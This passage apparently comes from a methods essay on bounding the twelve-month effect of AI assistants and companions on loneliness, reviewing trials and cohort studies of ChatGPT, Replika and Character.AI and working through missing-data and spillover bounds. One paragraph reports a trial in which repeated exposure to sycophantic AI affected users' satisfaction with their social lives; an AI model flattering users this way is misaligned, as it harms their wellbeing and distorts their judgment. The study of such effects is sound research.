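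Suppose that a plain companion raised week-4 loneliness by 0.02 and one with voice and memory raised it by 0.08. The company wants to launch memory without voice. Together the two features add 0.06. If neither feature alone can change the effect by more than 0.05, memory adds between 0.01 and 0.05, and the new version's effect lies between 0.03 and 0.07. This assumes that the features' effects add up. If the features can also interact, but by no more than the smaller of their two separate effects, the lower end of the new version's range falls to 0.025.

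### When one person's use affects another

So far, we have assumed that each person's loneliness depends only on their own use. But a non-user whose friends all talk to companions may see less of them and become lonelier. In *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings*, Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the direct effect of a person's own treatment and the spillover effect of treating the people around them.

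Suppose that every extra 10% of a person's friends who use the mode raises that person's chance of loneliness at month 12 by 0.01. If 60% of users' friends and 40% of non-users' friends use it, then 0.02 of the estimated 0.12 comes from friends' use and 0.10 is the direct effect. If everyone used the mode instead of no one, the chance of loneliness would rise by 0.20, with 0.10 from people's own use and 0.10 from their friends' use. A year-long trial that randomised individuals would miss the part from friends' use, because about the same share of friends would use the mode in both arms.

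Schröder and colleagues derive bounds for cases where the analyst has the wrong model of spillovers, for example by counting all friends equally when close friends matter more. Their method needs a complete map of who is connected to whom and assumes no unmeasured confounding. A companion company has no such map and can't rule out unmeasured confounding. It could instead randomise whole schools or towns, or limit its claim to the effect of one more person turning the mode on at current levels of use.

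### Adding the allowances together

None of these problems has to be large to matter in combination. Under latent unconfoundedness, suppose that

- each trial rate may be off by 0.05, which moves the estimate by up to 0.04
- the 30% of people with missing records may have month-12 rates that differ by up to 0.10 from those of similar people with records, which moves it by up to 0.06
- an update may have changed the links with the mode by up to 0.03, which moves it by up to 0.03

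The estimate of 0.12 then becomes a range of −0.01 to 0.25, which doesn't yet allow for hidden confounding among people with the same S(d). If the trial tested last year's version, the company can restrict its claim to that version and drop the allowance for product differences. The range is then 0.02 to 0.22, which supports a finding of harm, but only for a version people can no longer use.

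## What can existing studies of AI assistants and companions support?

The trials of AI assistants and companions described here last between five days and five weeks. Two studies follow people for about a year, but one had only 114 participants left by then, and the other was not randomised. No two of these studies together provide everything needed to bound a twelve-month effect on loneliness.

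### Four weeks of ChatGPT

One of the two largest trials comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

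The current version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. Randomisation protects only the first result from confounding. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another paper on the same trial, participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They chose whether to talk for longer, and someone having a lonely month may well do so. The finding about heavy use is therefore open to unmeasured confounding, as deployment logs are, even though the data come from a trial.

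Participants' assignments affected what they talked about. In the personal condition, more than 40% of conversations were about emotional support, a much higher share than in the other two conditions. The 2026 paper also reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

An earlier account of the trial was more favourable to voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) associated voice with better well-being after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But voice may affect how long people talk. If it keeps lonely people talking for longer, voice and text users with equal minutes differ in how lonely they were to begin with, and the comparison loses the benefit of randomisation. The comparison without this adjustment is safer because it keeps that benefit.

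It is also fairly imprecise. With about 327 people in each of the three groups and no adjustment for loneliness at the start, a 95% interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 0.15 standard deviations either way. Adjustment would narrow the interval, but a small effect could still go undetected.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT, using automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random sample of the mode's users. They received 4,076 responses to a short survey and followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. Very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues.

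In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. Voice may encourage people to talk about their feelings, or people who already want to talk about their feelings may switch to voice.

### Two weeks without AI

In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day had to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03), and that group met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey (p = 0.02). The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

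In an estimate of how AI affects its users, D = 1 means keeping the assistant and S is loneliness after two weeks. The follow-up adds an outcome at about four weeks, but nothing later. A two-week break also differs from a year without AI, because over a year people may find other tools or get used to managing without one. Participants who had taken the longer break said they used AI less afterwards, so the 0.16 figure may partly reflect lighter use after the trial. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly.

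The reduction in loneliness was larger for people with older accounts (an interaction of −0.11, p = 0.02), but had no detectable relationship with daily minutes of use. The paper suggests that AI may become more deeply embedded in people's routines. However, the difference between old and new accounts can't show that harm from AI builds up over the years, or replace a measurement at month 12, because nobody randomised when people opened their accounts. Early adopters may have different jobs and social lives, and people who disliked what ChatGPT did to their lives may have left before the trial began.

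Recruitment also limits the result. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded many who depend on it at work. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so we may learn little from them about people who use AI companions.

The two groups also dropped out at different rates. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of controls. Money may be part of the reason, since people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and controls only $5.71. The main analysis assumes that answers are missing at random, given the recorded data, and a reweighted analysis gave similar results.

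Lee bounds require less. The share to trim from the two-week group is (0.859 − 0.743)/0.859 = 0.135. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the loneliest or least lonely 13.5% moves that group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations, so the estimate of −0.10 becomes a range of −0.35 to 0.15.

Scores from before the trial can narrow this range. If they predict later loneliness with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.6, the range is −0.25 to 0.05. The same calculation for the follow-up, which 76.1% of one group and 65.5% of the other answered, gives −0.32 to −0.01. These figures are rough and exclude sampling error, but unequal dropout could plausibly account for the whole difference at two weeks. The figures also assume that the longer break made nobody less likely to answer, but some people may have quit because they wanted their assistant back.

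Among people who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of controls kept to their assignment. The trial's browser extension could detect ChatGPT use on phones too, but it could not detect other assistants there.

### Replika and personalised chatbots

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) comes closest to the invented companion trial. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Neither loneliness nor social health differed significantly between the groups at any of the four surveys. The Replika group had a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

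Only 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. Even if the two groups' average loneliness had been identical, a simple 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 0.3 standard deviations. The result is therefore compatible with an effect up to three times as large as the one in the deactivation trial, in either direction. Four weeks later, the researchers asked participants about social health and continued use, but not about loneliness.

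Other trials compare versions of a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, to participants' survey answers in another, and to no personal information in the third. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups.

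Akbulut and colleagues attribute this rise to repeated exposure. That seems likely, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of exposure from that of answering the same questions every day. After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice. This did not happen in the survey group. The drop in comfort could be an early sign of a slow effect on friendships, but the study measured neither loneliness nor any outcome after the fifth session.

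Akbulut and colleagues also describe two other trials. In a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as a friend but had no effect on their social and emotional health. In a 2026 trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated exposure to sycophantic AI affected people's satisfaction with their social lives. In the second trial, D is a sycophantic model instead of an ordinary one, and S is satisfaction with human contact. To bound the effect at month 12, an analyst would also need logs that show how sycophantic each person's model was, linked to an outcome a year later.

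### A five-week trial with a one-year follow-up

One of these experiments reaches month 12. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked an active group to use an AI assistant for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while a comparison group used AI and the internet as usual. The researchers balanced the groups by gender, mental-health conditions and previous AI use. Of the 149 people who finished, 89 were in the active group and 60 in the comparison group. Attachment to the AI rose considerably in the active group.

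A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the 149 participants for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the active group averaged 6.38 and the usual-use group 5.60. The difference of 0.78 (uncorrected p = 0.024) is not significant after correction for the eight outcomes they compared. They conclude that the experiment left no detectable difference and pool the two groups in the rest of their analysis.

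That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out who develops problematic use, but it is weak evidence that the five weeks had no effect on loneliness. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.5 points before correction, which includes some large effects. But the active group was already 0.29 points lonelier at the start. If that gap was the same among those who came back, it would account for more than a third of the later difference.

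Bounds can show how much the missing people matter. The survey reached 69 of the 89 people in the active group and 45 of the 60 in the other. If the missing scores could be anything from 3 to 9, the averages for everyone who finished the five weeks are

- active group: between 5.62 and 6.97
- usual-use group: between 4.95 and 6.45

so the difference lies between −0.83 and 2.02. This range omits the quarter of participants who dropped out during the five weeks.

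The range is narrower if we limit how much the missing people can differ from those who returned. If their average differs from that of returning members of the same group by at most x points, the lower end is 0.78 − 0.47x, which reaches zero at x = 1.64. For that to happen, the 35 missing people would have to differ a lot from those who returned, and in opposite directions in the two groups. They were younger and more impulsive than those who returned, and 74% of them reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. Sampling error and the gap at the start are probably bigger problems than the missing people.

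These figures measure the effect of five weeks of encouragement, not a year of use. After those five weeks, everyone did as they liked, and the control group could use AI throughout. Because the researchers did not measure loneliness at week 5, nobody can estimate how strongly early loneliness is linked to later loneliness.

They did measure dependence on AI at week 5 and a year later. An analyst could withhold the later dependence scores, predict the long-term effect from the earlier ones, and compare the prediction with the experimental result, much as Park and Sasaki did with class sizes. But the difference in dependence at month 12 was 0.48 on a scale from 5 to 20, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.4, so quite different predictions would be consistent with the result.

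### A year of Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, so it covers a relevant product over a long enough period. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being. The indirect associations were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Heavier users also spent less time with other people, which could explain their lower well-being. But the study measured time with others only in the second survey, so people who felt worse may instead have begun to see others less.

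All participants had used Character.AI for more than a month before the first survey, and half for more than a year, so the study includes no one who had never used a companion. Participants' well-being in that survey may already reflect the companion's effect, and adjusting for it could remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Because they chose to stop, the analyst can't simply use them in place of people who never started.

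Suppose we rescale well-being to run from 0 to 1 and ask how a year of access affected the 1,182 people in the first survey. The second survey covers 37% of them, so their average outcome is uncertain by 0.63. Their average without the companion could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst-case range for the effect has a width of 1.63, out of a possible 2. In the invented logs, the range for the effect among users had a width of 1.

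The people who returned were also unrepresentative, since those with lower well-being and less intensive use were more likely to come back. About 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the recruitment site, which is mildly reassuring because people may leave a survey site for reasons unrelated to companions. The paper uses a statistical correction for selective return, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences between those who returned and those who didn't.

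### What each study lacks

The table lists what each study could contribute to a bound on a twelve-month effect. Chandra and colleagues' trial and its follow-up share a row.

| Study | D | S | Y | Randomised | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and type of conversation | Loneliness at week 4 | None | D, but not amount of use | People without a chatbot, and a late outcome |
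| Phang and colleagues, ordinary use | Heavier or lighter voice use | Emotional cues, survey answers | Use over three months | Nothing | A loneliness scale, non-users, month 12 |
| Deactivation trial | AI kept or removed | Loneliness at two weeks | Loneliness two weeks later | D, but not account age | Month 12, and matching logs |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Loneliness at week 3 | Social health four weeks later | D | Loneliness after week 3 |
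| Akbulut and colleagues | Type of personalisation | Closeness and advice-seeking after five days | None | D | Loneliness, people without a chatbot, a late outcome |
| Chandra and colleagues, Suh and colleagues | Encouraged or usual use | Dependence at week 5 | Loneliness and dependence at month 12 | D, within balanced groups | Loneliness at week 5, and enough people |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Heavier or lighter companion use | Well-being after a month or more of use | Well-being at month 12 | Nothing | Never-users, and a measurement before use |

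None of these studies combines a trial with logs to bound a long-term effect. Phang and colleagues come closest. They report both a trial and an analysis of ordinary use and call the two approaches complementary, but they don't use one to correct the other. The applications of combined bounds described earlier concern preschool and job training. Researchers at WeChat and DoorDash estimated later effects from experiments alone, and the outcomes were use of a search function and business metrics.

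### The best-matched pair

The OpenAI and MIT trial and OpenAI's records of ordinary use are the best pair of datasets to combine. Both concern ChatGPT, the same classifiers can process both sets of conversations, and OpenAI can link survey answers to accounts. Their shared treatment is voice (D = 1) instead of text (D = 0).

The published data don't allow even a worst-case range for loneliness that is narrower than the scale itself. Everyone in the usage study had used Advanced Voice Mode, so it has no text-only group. The survey covered how people regard ChatGPT and whether their desire to be with others had changed, but it did not include the trial's loneliness questionnaire. An analyst could study an outcome the classifiers detect, such as signs of dependence, but only over three months and only after adding text-only users. People who use ChatGPT little also produce less text to classify,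 so finding no signs of dependence in their conversations is weaker evidence that they are not dependent.

OpenAI could fill these gaps by putting the trial's questionnaire to voice and text users four weeks after they start, and again at month 12. The company could then calculate all the bounds from the earlier sections. Take high loneliness as a yes-or-no outcome, and suppose that the trial's effect at week 4 is exactly zero:

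| Assumption | Long-term effect of voice |
|---|---|
| None | A range of width 1 that includes zero |
| Treatment invariance | Zero |
| Latent unconfoundedness | The average month-12 difference between voice and text users who were equally lonely at week 4 |
| Equi-confounding | The month-12 difference between voice and text users, minus their week-4 difference |
| Latent unconfoundedness, relaxed by δ or Γ | A range around the latent-unconfoundedness estimate |

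A null trial result therefore leads to quite different conclusions under different assumptions. Latent unconfoundedness is hard to defend here because people may choose voice when they want to talk about their feelings, and a questionnaire at week 4 might not capture that reason.

The trial's effect may not be exactly zero. If a quarter of the people in each group were highly lonely, the 95% interval for the effect of voice would be about −0.07 to 0.07. Under treatment invariance, the long-term effect would also have to lie roughly within that interval. The open-ended condition is the most like ordinary use, but it had only about 109 people for each type of voice or text, so its interval would widen to about −0.12 to 0.12.

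The trial's results may not hold outside the trial, even for those people. A reminder to talk to ChatGPT every day may lead to different conversations from the ones people start on their own. The trial also assigned text to people who might have preferred voice, and voice to people who might have found it uncomfortable.

This pair also can't show how using ChatGPT affects people compared with not using it, because everyone in both sources used it. A company's logs contain non-users of a feature but not people who never opened an account. To study the whole product, researchers would have to find those people through a population survey and ask them the same questions on the same schedule. The deactivation trial could supply the short-term comparison, but only for people who already use AI.

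### Why figures from different scales can't be combined

An early effect from the Replika trial can't be directly combined with a late outcome from the Character.AI cohort because the two studies measured loneliness differently, even though both concern companions and recruited through Prolific. The Replika trial used 20 questions, each scored from 0 to 3, while the Character.AI survey had a single statement about feeling lonely among its well-being items. Suh and colleagues used three questions with a total score between 3 and 9.

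The bounds depend on how S relates to Y in the same people, for example how lonely people are at month 12 if they scored 30 on the 20-question scale at week 3. The Character.AI study can't supply this, because nobody in it answered that questionnaire. Turning each scale into a yes-or-no outcome doesn't help, since a cut-off on one scale may classify 30% of people as lonely while a cut-off on another classifies 15% of the same people as lonely.

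Dividing by the standard deviation puts every study's result in the same unit, but the size of that unit depends on how much scores vary in the sample. In Chandra and colleagues' active group, the standard deviation of loneliness was 1.59 points at the start. The difference that Suh and colleagues report a year later implies a standard deviation of about 1.81 across the two groups. A one-point change on the same questionnaire is therefore 0.63 standard deviations by the first figure and 0.55 by the second. Chandra and colleagues had deliberately recruited lonely people, which may have narrowed the spread of scores and so made the same change look larger.

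The studies also differ in the treatments they examine. The deactivation trial's 0.10 is the effect of taking a general assistant away from people who already used it. The Replika result comes from people whom researchers told to start using a companion. The Character.AI figures of 0.02 to 0.03 are regression associations with heavier use, not differences between users and non-users. Averaging these numbers, or multiplying an early effect from one study by an association from another, would not estimate the effect of any treatment that people actually received.

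A common scale would solve only part of this problem. The deactivation trial and the Character.AI study both take well-being questions from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, a standard questionnaire, so well-being is better suited than loneliness to combining their results. But people in the deactivation trial mostly used ChatGPT for work, while those in the Character.AI study talked to characters. Having a small sample of people answer both loneliness questionnaires could help convert scores between them, provided the conversion is the same for users and non-users. The trial and the long-term records would still need to cover the same product and the same choice.
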